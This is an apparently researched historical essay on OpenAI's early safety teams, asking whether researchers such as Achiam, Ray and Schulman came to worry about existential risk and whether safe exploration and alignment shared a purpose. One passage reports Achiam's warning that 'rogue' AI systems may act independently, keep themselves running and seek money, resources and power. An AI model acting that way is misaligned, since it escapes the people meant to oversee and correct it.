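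This fits poorly with the existential-risk view, because within about a year of saying that safety research was badly neglected, he gave up leading it to oversee work that made AI more capable. But he had already told Wiblin that OpenAI believed safety researchers need to be at the forefront of AI, partly because this gives them a better chance of building safety into the final system. He also continued to co-write safety papers after 2017, including those on debate, amplification, GPT-2 and Safety Gym. The move suggests that safety was not his only aim, but he had never claimed it was. He told Wiblin that he had gone into AI because he wanted to understand intelligence and thought the technology could help end disease and war.

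### Safe exploration on the team's agenda

There is much less evidence that these concerns led the team to safe exploration. In 2016 Amodei said that "Concrete Problems" mostly summarized existing work on safe exploration and suggested how to combine that work with advances in robotics. When Wiblin asked him to explain one or two of the paper's five problems, he explained all of them except safe exploration. It is also missing from Christiano's 20 research directions, though this might not mean much because Christiano was looking for neglected topics.

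Even so, safe exploration became part of the team's work while Amodei was in charge. His speaker biography in *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* lists it among his team's subjects, along with involving people in the training of RL agents and making AI systems interpretable. Safe exploration also suited his strategy of studying simple versions of problems that could become serious in powerful systems. A robot that breaks a vase while learning has a similar fault to an AGI that damages an economy while learning, but researchers can experiment only on the robot.

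That connection is plausible, but neither Amodei nor Christiano has said on record that existential risk led him to take up safe exploration. Their concern about existential risk explains the work on human preferences, amplification and debate well, but it is a weaker explanation for the years of work on cost limits for simulated robots, most of which other people did.

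## The view that safe-exploration researchers came to share the concern

Another view of the safety team is that some researchers arrived with ordinary worries about machines doing damage, then picked up the concern about existential risk from colleagues such as Christiano and Amodei. Something like this happened to Geoffrey Irving, who formed his views on safety while working with Christiano. This view may also describe Joshua Achiam and Alex Ray, who had backgrounds in engineering and did much of OpenAI's work on cost limits. Among the safe-exploration researchers, Achiam fits it best. He brought a safety algorithm from Berkeley, stayed at OpenAI for almost nine years, and left as its "chief futurist".

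### Achiam's route to OpenAI

Achiam's website biography, *About Me*, lists bachelor's degrees in physics and aerospace engineering from the University of Florida. He then went to Berkeley, where Pieter Abbeel and Shankar Sastry supervised his doctorate. In 2016 he and Sastry published a method for agents that seldom receive any reward. It gave the agent a small extra reward for reaching states that its own model of the world had predicted badly, so the agent sought out surprising states instead of exploring at random. This research was about efficient exploration and had little to do with safety. CPO followed in 2017.

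OpenAI hired Achiam as an intern in the summer of 2017 and gave him a permanent job in December. The job was in safety research, according to TechYes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017* (2026). But a paper he presented with Amodei, Abbeel and Harrison Edwards in 2017 was also about exploration in general. They gave an agent a random label and had a second network guess it from the agent's behavior. The agent earned reward when the guess was right, so it learned to behave differently for each label. Simulated robots trained this way learned several ways of moving without being set a task.

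Achiam's later record supports the view that his motivation changed. A few months after arriving, he was arguing with Elon Musk about the dangers of AGI. In 2019 he opposed turning OpenAI's research into products. By 2026 his biography gave one of his goals as ensuring "that the long-term future of humanity is good", which is close to the definition of reducing existential risk. In his 2021 thesis, he thanks colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who taught him something or "inspired me to focus on real problems of consequence". His interests seem to have widened because of the people around him.

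The thanks are weaker evidence than they first appear. Achiam names 22 people, several of whom did not work on safety, and doesn't say which problems he had in mind. He separately thanks Amodei for teaching him to discard broken ideas and accept what experiments showed, but this is a lesson in how to do research, and he doesn't connect it with AI risk.

Achiam could also have heard about alignment at Berkeley, before he joined OpenAI. He thanks Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell among his friends and colleagues there, and both studied how machines can learn what people want. In the thesis he cites "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a 2016 paper that Hadfield-Menell co-wrote with Abbeel, Achiam's supervisor, about a robot that has to work out a person's goal while helping to achieve it. None of this shows what he believed in 2016.

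### The argument with Musk

The earliest dated evidence of Achiam's concern about AGI is his account of a 2018 staff meeting, held when Musk was stepping down from OpenAI's board. Achiam described the meeting in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for the benefit of insiders. Piedmont Exedra, a local California newspaper, reported what Achiam told the jury.

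Achiam said that Musk told 50 or 60 employees that Tesla would speed up its own AI work and might recruit the same engineers. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if this set off a race to build AGI. Achiam joined in and called such a race an "unsafe proposition". He thought it reckless to build something so poorly understood before making sure it was safe.

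According to Achiam, Musk became defensive and called him a jackass. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, noted that Musk contradicted this in his testimony. Musk said he might have told someone in a friendly way not to be a jackass, but denied calling anyone a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Amodei gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

Achiam was a friendly witness for OpenAI, and admitted under cross-examination that his equity in the company had been worth more than $10 million. He was also recalling a conversation from long ago. But he and Musk disagreed about the insult, and the trophy, if he described it accurately, suggests that colleagues at the time thought he had stood up for safety.

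Musk left the board in February 2018, so Achiam had probably been on the permanent staff for about two months when he challenged him. That is very little time to go from worrying about robots to confronting one of the company's founders about AGI in front of everyone, so it seems more likely that he arrived with some interest in the subject. But the safety staff had already raised the danger of a race before he spoke, and he may have been repeating an argument he had recently learned from them. He could also have thought a race was reckless without believing that AGI could cause human extinction.

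### The doctoral thesis

Achiam finished his thesis in the spring of 2021, after more than three years at OpenAI. In the introduction, he writes that as long as everyone lives on one planet, "errant asteroids and other threats" could wipe out humanity, so people will have to search for habitable planets in a very hostile environment. He uses this to introduce the problem of exploring safely when staying at home is not an option. So he thought people should act to prevent extinction, but the danger he names is asteroids. This is perhaps unsurprising, since he has a degree in aerospace and his biography gives his other goal as making faster-than-light travel real.

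He discusses the risks of AI at more length in the closing chapter, "Epilogues", where he complains that most AI safety researchers seem not to know how other engineers handle safety. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers distinguish a *loss*, which is actual harm, from a *hazard*, a condition likely to lead to a loss unless someone controls it. For the widget arm, a broken finger would be a loss, and moving at full speed with a person in reach would be a hazard. The engineers might require the arm to slow down whenever anyone comes near, and check at several stages of the design that it does. They also examine the whole system, because parts that work correctly on their own can be dangerous together.

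Achiam thought some alignment researchers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do. They expected the old methods of specification to fail and so ignored them, which he called "throwing out the baby with the bathwater". His own support for constrained RL came from the engineering tradition behind those methods, since a cost limit is a written safety requirement.

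He acknowledged that his benchmark, Safety Gym, could do little for a real product. It can help researchers test whether a learning algorithm works, but its hazards are crude stand-ins for those in robotics, and most AI systems face quite different ones. Even the best constrained algorithm, he pointed out, would not make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone had first assembled correct medical data and a way to test the answers. He wanted researchers to build shared hazard analyses, datasets and tests for each field in which people use AI.

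All of these concerns stop well short of extinction, and the chapter does not discuss whether AI could cause it. But Achiam had challenged Musk about AGI three years before the 2021 thesis, so he evidently left at least some of his concerns about advanced AI out of his academic writing, as many researchers do. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that he was still a safety engineer with no particular interest in existential risk. This also weakens the argument from the 2017 CPO paper, which gives only practical reasons for safety and is the main evidence that he came to OpenAI without a concern about advanced AI. If he left such concerns out of the thesis, he could have left them out of CPO too, so the paper is a poor guide to what he thought about AGI in 2017.

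### A change of mind about commercial release

Achiam has described changing his mind on one subject while at OpenAI. In November 2023, days after the board fired Altman and then agreed to take him back, Achiam defended Altman's record in a series of public posts. He disclosed that he worked for the company and stood to gain financially from its success.

He recalled that in 2019 he had been firmly against commercializing AI. He feared that commercial incentives would harm the company and the safe deployment of AGI. He thought developers should greatly reduce the risks of AGI before using it for almost anything, and he wanted OpenAI to stick to pure scientific research. In 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing a product was a terrible idea.

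By 2023 he thought the opposite. He believed that releasing ChatGPT and giving outside programmers access to OpenAI's models had taught people an enormous amount about safety and had clearly done more good than harm. He now described safety as a negotiation about acceptable risk among everyone affected, who could take part only if they knew what was happening. He said public involvement had made him more relaxed about the future.

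OpenAI does seem to have influenced him, but he became less worried. These years don't fit very well with an account in which a robotics researcher grows steadily more alarmed about AGI around alignment researchers. His posts also suggest that he already held strong views about AGI by 2019, when he and Ray were finishing Safety Gym, which makes it harder to treat the benchmark as the work of people who thought only about robots.

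### Misalignment without imminent extinction

In September 2024 Altman announced that Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the team's tasks included explaining OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and keeping the company's internal operations consistent with that mission. Despite its name, the team was not responsible for aligning AI systems.

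By then Achiam had written a good deal in public about existential risk. He considered misalignment a real danger and objected when sceptics claimed everything would automatically turn out fine, but he harshly criticized predictions of imminent doom. He put the probability that misaligned AGI would kill all humans by 2032 at roughly one in a million. In a message to effective altruists, whose movement has funded much of the work on existential risk, he treated estimates of around 5 percent for this kind of outcome as a sign of unclear thinking.

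The one-in-a-million figure covers only a world in which misaligned AGI has physically killed everyone within a few years. It excludes a scenario in which people lose control of AI by 2032 and die out in 2040, as well as a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Achiam also accepted that AI could contribute to extinction without any system intending harm, for example by making some new superweapon possible. Even a tiny probability might motivate someone, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths.

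Still, Achiam's views were far from Christiano's. In 2021 he thought, as he had in his thesis, that AI developers could achieve safety by adapting general safety practices from other industries. He argued against the strongest version of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will try to acquire power and resources because these are useful for most goals. Accepting that idea gives people a reason to expect catastrophe by default. Because Achiam rejected it, he could regard misalignment as one serious engineering problem among several, which seems to have been roughly his view.

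### Warnings after leaving OpenAI

OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported. Achiam became chief futurist in February, to study how AI would change the world and what might go wrong. He left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counted him in a "spate of departures" from the company's safety and alignment teams, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

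His farewell message stopped short of a protest. He wrote that OpenAI needed both progress and safety, but warned that the wealth and power involved made it easy to lose focus. He urged the company to become more democratic because its work would affect all of humanity.

In September he went further. Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, a Bosnian version of a Forbes article, reports his warning that many "rogue" AI systems could exist within a few years, acting independently and trying to gain money, resources and power. He said he would not be especially surprised if a few existed already. He thought that models would not have to be much more advanced than those of 2026 to keep themselves running without human help, and that people in the industry avoided the subject mainly for psychological reasons. He considered it wishful thinking to rely entirely on containing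 AI systems or aligning them.

Achiam did not expect rogue systems to cause the catastrophe that many people fear, because they would have to compete for resources with AI systems better aligned with human interests. In a later post, he said that he did not see the situation as hopeless or humanity as doomed, and he called for people to understand the problem and prepare for harmful models.

He had earlier disputed the strongest argument that AI systems will seek power, and was now predicting that many of them would, though he still did not predict extinction. This is probably the clearest increase in his concern about AI. But it came nine years after he joined OpenAI and two months after he left, and AI systems had changed enormously in the meantime, so it is poor evidence of what Christiano or Amodei might have persuaded him of in 2017.

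### Ray and Schulman

Alex Ray's move from robotics to safety is clearer than his reasons for it. He had worked as an aerial-robotics engineer before OpenAI announced his arrival in January 2017. That year he co-authored "Hindsight Experience Replay", which described a method for helping robots learn from failure. If a robot arm tries to push a puck to a target and leaves it 20 centimetres to the left, the algorithm also stores the attempt as if that spot had been the target, so the arm learns something about reaching it. Ray also helped announce the work on human preferences in 2017, and in 2019 he was first author of the Safety Gym paper.

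This was a change of subject, but it may not have been a change of motivation, because a robotics engineer already has reasons to care about robots that crash. If Ray is the commenter Aray who discussed safe exploration with Evan Hubinger, then he was taking part in alignment researchers' debates after Safety Gym came out. His examples there were of damage to robots, not extinction. We can't tell from them what he thought before he joined, or whether he had come to worry about anything larger by then.

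John Schulman's case poses a different difficulty, because his first work on safety came too early for OpenAI's safety team to have prompted it. Fortune (2024) reports that he joined OpenAI just after finishing his doctorate at Berkeley and stayed for almost nine years. His earlier work on TRPO at Berkeley did not address harm separately. In June 2016, only months after joining OpenAI and before Amodei arrived there, he co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Writing it with Amodei and Christiano may have persuaded him to take an interest in accidents, but that collaboration spanned more than one laboratory.

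Schulman later helped launch ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI leaders had founded (Fortune, 2026), saying that he wanted to focus more on alignment. His stated reason for changing jobs is better evidence of what mattered to him than his name on a paper. But alignment is obviously useful to anyone who builds chat assistants, and he could have cared deeply about it without thinking that AI might end humanity. His announcement also came eight years after "Concrete Problems", so it doesn't establish when his interest began.

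### Telling selection from persuasion

Even if Achiam, Ray and Schulman had all been deeply worried about existential risk by 2024, this wouldn't show that OpenAI had caused their worry, because people who are already interested in advanced AI are more likely to apply to a company that wants to build it.

Hypothetical numbers illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reinforcement learning researchers take the risk from AGI seriously. If 30 percent of those 100 apply to OpenAI, and only 3 percent of the other 900 do, the company receives 30 applications from worried researchers and 27 from the rest. Even if it hired from this pool at random, more than half of its recruits would be worried about AGI, compared with a tenth of the field. If they first mentioned the worry publicly after joining, an outsider might easily conclude that their new colleagues had persuaded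 them, when they had been worried before they applied.

OpenAI probably attracted people in this way. OpenAI had publicly linked its work on human preferences to long-term safety three months before Achiam's internship began. A researcher who thought AGI was a fantasy could have gone to a university or a robotics firm. In court, Achiam called OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone "one of the highest and noblest callings we could possibly have". He may have felt that way when he applied or come to feel it over nine years at the company.

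But the effect has limits, because people can be interested in advanced AI without fearing it, and OpenAI had other attractions. It had robots, plenty of computing power and some of the best researchers in reinforcement learning, including Achiam's supervisor, Abbeel. Ray could have joined for the robotics, and Achiam because Abbeel was there.

Selection also continues after hiring. Employees who find the company's mission absurd may leave sooner, while those who believe in it stay and take jobs in which people ask them about AGI. Achiam led a team whose job was to explain the mission, so he talked about it. Someone's first public statement may date from when they first had a reason to speak, and their concern could be much older.

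Better evidence would have to date from before a researcher joined OpenAI. If Achiam had dismissed the risk from AGI in an application letter, email or forum post from early 2017, his later statements would look like a real change. If he had described the same worry in 2016, OpenAI could not have converted him. Comparing him with similar researchers who went elsewhere would also help. David Held and Aviv Tamar wrote the CPO paper with him and did not list OpenAI as an affiliation. If they had become just as concerned about AI by 2026, the more likely cause would be AI's general progress, which they all watched.

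Failing that, the next best evidence is a person's own account of how their view changed and why. Irving gave one when he recalled his months of conversations with Christiano. Achiam gave one about commercial release, including the years, the argument with Altman and the experience that changed his mind. Such memories can be wrong or self-serving, but they are much better evidence of persuasion than a job title or a warning issued nine years later.

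## The view that two research programmes shared an employer

OpenAI's safety researchers may never have had a common purpose. Christiano, Irving and their colleagues could have been preparing for AI too capable for people to supervise, while Achiam, Ray and their colleagues were trying to stop learning machines from doing damage. On this view, the two groups borrowed tools and vocabulary from each other and both called their work safety, but neither adopted the other's aims. No historian, journalist or former employee seems to have defended this view in print, so the evidence for it comes from team names, acknowledgements and the reasons researchers gave in their papers.

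The groups shared tools, but this is weak evidence that they shared a purpose. Both trained neural networks by RL and used the KL divergence to keep a new policy close to an old one. OpenAI also used RL to train agents that played the strategy game Dota, which doesn't suggest that the people building them feared human extinction. The word "safety" is hardly better evidence, since people used it both for stopping a robot from putting a wet mop in a socket and for preventing human extinction.

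### From one safety team to several

In 2017 OpenAI had one safety team. TWIML, which published an interview with Amodei that November, lists robustness and alignment as two areas that he and his team worked on. Robustness means, roughly, that a system keeps behaving well in unfamiliar conditions. Amodei may have seen the two areas as halves of a single problem, or the team may have been too small to divide.

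OpenAI also had little research on constraints at that point. CPO was a Berkeley project, and Achiam didn't get a permanent job at OpenAI until December 2017. For most of 2017, the researchers working on the two programmes mostly had different employers, so this view applies better to 2018 and 2019.

By late 2019 at least two groups had names. In his thesis, Achiam thanks Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke for working with him "on the Safe Exploration team at OpenAI". *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work of OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team in the second half of 2019. The team's main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, and it was apparently a branch of the Reflection team, which Irving led. Koehler, in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, also refers to OpenAI's "safety teams" in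 the plural.

It is less clear who led Safe Exploration. Achiam doesn't single anyone out in his acknowledgements, and he and Ray took equal credit for the Safety Gym paper. OpenAI thanked Mira Murati for "supporting the project team", which suggests she had some responsibility for it. When Amodei left in December 2020, OpenAI put her in charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman described safety as a key part of the job. But this was a year after Safety Gym came out, so it doesn't show that she managed the safety researchers in 2019.

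This view would predict separate teams, but they are also common in organisations with a single aim. A car maker has different engineers for brakes and headlights, and both groups want to prevent crashes.

### Who thanked whom

The acknowledgements suggest that the teams worked with different people. In the Safety Gym announcement, OpenAI thanked 17 people, including Dennison, Knight and Stooke for discussions, research and testing. It also thanked Amanda Askell, Jack Clark and Miles Brundage for help with measuring AI safety and with what such measurements meant for policy. Christiano and Irving are not on the list. Barnes and colleagues thanked 13 people by name, as well as the wider Reflection team. None of the 13 is one of the five people Achiam places on Safe Exploration. Askell is the only person on both lists.

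These lists record who helped with a particular document, so a missing name doesn't prove that someone had no connection to the research. Barnes and colleagues don't thank Amodei either, though he had co-written the debate paper that their project followed up.

The way the Safety Gym researchers cited their OpenAI colleagues may be more informative. Ray and colleagues surveyed about seven definitions of safety, and cited the OpenAI papers on preferences, amplification and debate under just one, that an agent should act in accordance with human preferences. Others included never entering a state that people have labelled unsafe, always being able to undo mistakes, and avoiding results that vary widely. They treated their OpenAI colleagues' work as one school of thought among several. When they argued for constraints, they drew on a different tradition, citing NASA's safety requirements and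 a textbook on safety-critical systems.

Achiam's thesis is arranged similarly. One half is about agents that explore efficiently when rewards are rare or absent, and the other is about agents that explore safely. He presents both as answers to questions about exploration, so the thesis groups his work on constraints with his work on curious robots, and alignment is a secondary theme.

Achiam's thanks to Christiano and Irving are the best evidence of personal influence between the groups. But he lists them separately from his research collaborators, and adds that naming everyone at OpenAI who had taught him something important, or whose friendship and collaboration he valued, would reproduce "more than half of the org chart". The thanks show that he knew them and valued what he learned, but not that he took up their research aims.

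### What each group thought could go wrong

The papers give different reasons for the research. Ray and colleagues wanted to prevent robots from injuring people, AI systems from damaging power grids, and question-answering systems from giving false medical information, all harms that an expert could in principle recognise. Irving and colleagues were instead concerned with cases where training with human judgments fails because the task is "too complicated for a human to directly judge".

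A system that answers questions about chest pain could have both problems. While it is learning, it might tell a patient with a heart attack to rest at home. Any doctor could see that the answer was wrong, but the patient may already have followed it. This is a problem of safe exploration. Years later, a much more capable system might recommend an unusual treatment for reasons no doctor can follow. If the doctors approve it because it sounds convincing, their approval trains the system to sound convincing. A limit on harmful answers would not help, because nobody could count them. Debate is meant to help the doctors see such errors.

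Barnes and colleagues used a similar example to explain their research. If someone hires a physicist and pays them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, the physicist has a reason to be lazy and wrong. They expected the same problem with an AI system that knew more physics than any human, even if human ratings worked well for the AI of 2019.

OpenAI's public account of long-term safety that year matched the Reflection team's concerns. *AI safety needs social scientists* described the goal as making advanced AI reliably do what people want. OpenAI hoped to achieve this by asking people what they want and training AI on the answers, and gave the work on preferences, debate and amplification as examples. The journal version, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), appeared in February, nine months before Safety Gym. It defines human values as, roughly, whatever causes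 people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection. Researchers have to study people to learn about these values, but the plan doesn't require a robot or a cost limit.

### An ice cube and a robot dog

Daily work in the two groups was just as different. While the Safe Exploration team was preparing its benchmark of simulated robots, the Reflection-Humans team was paying contractors to argue about physics. Barnes and colleagues took short, tricky questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, another debater defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who didn't know the physics had to choose. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes.

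Early debates fell short of this, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, or change the subject by asking another. The team then made debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, but liars could still escape by reinterpreting their own words. For example, a debater who had written "the density changes" could later say it meant the density of the ice alone, or of the ice and air together, whichever was more convenient.

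The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which an honest debater could ask the same question of several copies of the opponent that could not talk to each other. If one copy meant the ice and another meant the ice and air together, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction. An AI system is easy to copy, but with people the team had to approximate this, for instance by having two people play each side.

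None of this is obviously useful for training a four-legged robot to avoid vases, and a better way of adjusting penalties would not have helped the judges with the ice cube. The groups could have exchanged staff and ideas, but their main technical problems were very different.

Still, two programmes can work on different problems and share an aim. In their reply to critics of constraints, Ray and colleagues had presented their work as a complement to research on human preferences. In the OpenAI announcement, they listed combining constraints with human preferences among the three open problems that interested them most. They suggested using Safety Gym to test whether agents could learn safety requirements from people instead of from a written cost function.

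They also proposed two experiments on transfer. One would change an agent's safety requirements but keep its task. The other would change the task but keep the safety requirements, to check whether the agent forgot to be safe while learning. Researchers who saw their work as unrelated to alignment would have had little reason to plan experiments on learning safety requirements from people, though all of these experiments were still only plans in November 2019.

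### The authors of the CPO paper

If constraints and existential-risk motivation were unconnected, people who worked on the same constrained method might have gone on to hold very different views. The CPO paper had four authors, which allows a small comparison. Achiam joined OpenAI and eventually spoke in public about the dangers of advanced AI. David Held and Aviv Tamar, whose guidance on CPO Achiam called "invaluable", did not co-write the Safety Gym paper or the later work on PID control. Pieter Abbeel co-wrote the PID paper in 2020.

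Abbeel had also worked on how machines can learn what people want. He co-wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and, with Rohin Shah and others, the 2019 paper "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", which Ray and colleagues cite. "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" starts from the idea that people leave traces of their preferences in places they have arranged. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, for instance, the people who use the room have probably been taking care not to knock it over. Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, therefore contributed to both kinds of research over several years, which counts against a sharp division between the fields but doesn't show what he thought about extinction.

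In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A signature from Held, Tamar or Abbeel would be evidence of concern in 2023, but only weak evidence of their views in 2017, because the statement came six years after CPO and several months after the release of ChatGPT. Not signing would be even weaker evidence, because most AI researchers didn't sign.

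Four people are too few to show much. Abbeel also had an OpenAI affiliation, which makes him a poor comparison with Achiam and leaves only Held and Tamar. If Achiam, Held and Tamar each had a one in four chance of coming to worry publicly about advanced AI, regardless of where they worked, Achiam would be the only one to do so about one time in seven.

### Hilton on why people joined OpenAI

Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who had given feedback on the Safety Gym paper, wrote in 2022 about why his colleagues had joined the company. He believed that only a minority of employees would name reducing existential risk from AI as their top reason, and that many more would name reducing risk of some kind or other principles in OpenAI's charter. Existential risk was a substantial motivation for a larger proportion of those who joined to work on safety, and some employees came to care about it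 after they arrived.

This makes it quite plausible that safety researchers at OpenAI had mixed motives in 2019. But Hilton was reporting strong impressions rather than survey results, and Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft. He was also describing a much larger company, with about 100 researchers working on making AI more capable, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Most of the people he had in mind may have arrived after 2019. His remark that some employees developed the concern at OpenAI also supports the view that colleagues persuaded each other.

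Two of his other observations fit the idea of separate programmes better. He thought OpenAI's leaders mostly let researchers choose their own directions, which would have allowed people with different aims to work there without agreeing. He also identified the Reflection team, with seven members, as the main group working on alignment at the end of 2020, apart from researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks. He did not mention the Safe Exploration team. It may have dissolved by then, or people at OpenAI may not have counted its subject as alignment.

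One reader replied that many employees who cared about safety had worked in other roles, including engineering. If so, a person's team is a poor guide to their motives. An engineer who built language models might have been more worried about extinction than someone who tested robots for the safety team.

### Amodei's part in both lines

Amodei's publications are the strongest evidence against this view. He co-wrote the papers on human preferences, amplification and debate, and he also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, which had three authors. Authorship can reflect supervision more than daily work, and by 2019 he was directing research well beyond safety. But Achiam thanked him for lessons in how to do research, which suggests that he took a real interest in the work.

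He had told jefftk that the most valuable research for AI safety also has substantial value for solving present-day problems. So the near-term examples in the Safety Gym paper are poor evidence that he had set long-term concerns aside when he co-wrote it.

The people Amodei worked with did not necessarily share his reasons. A research director can see a connection between projects that the people doing them never think about. Dennison, Knight and Stooke helped to build and test Safety Gym, and could have done so because they liked robots, wanted better algorithms or cared about workplace injuries. The view that the two programmes only shared an employer is more plausible for them than for Amodei, though their names in the acknowledgements don't show what their reasons were.
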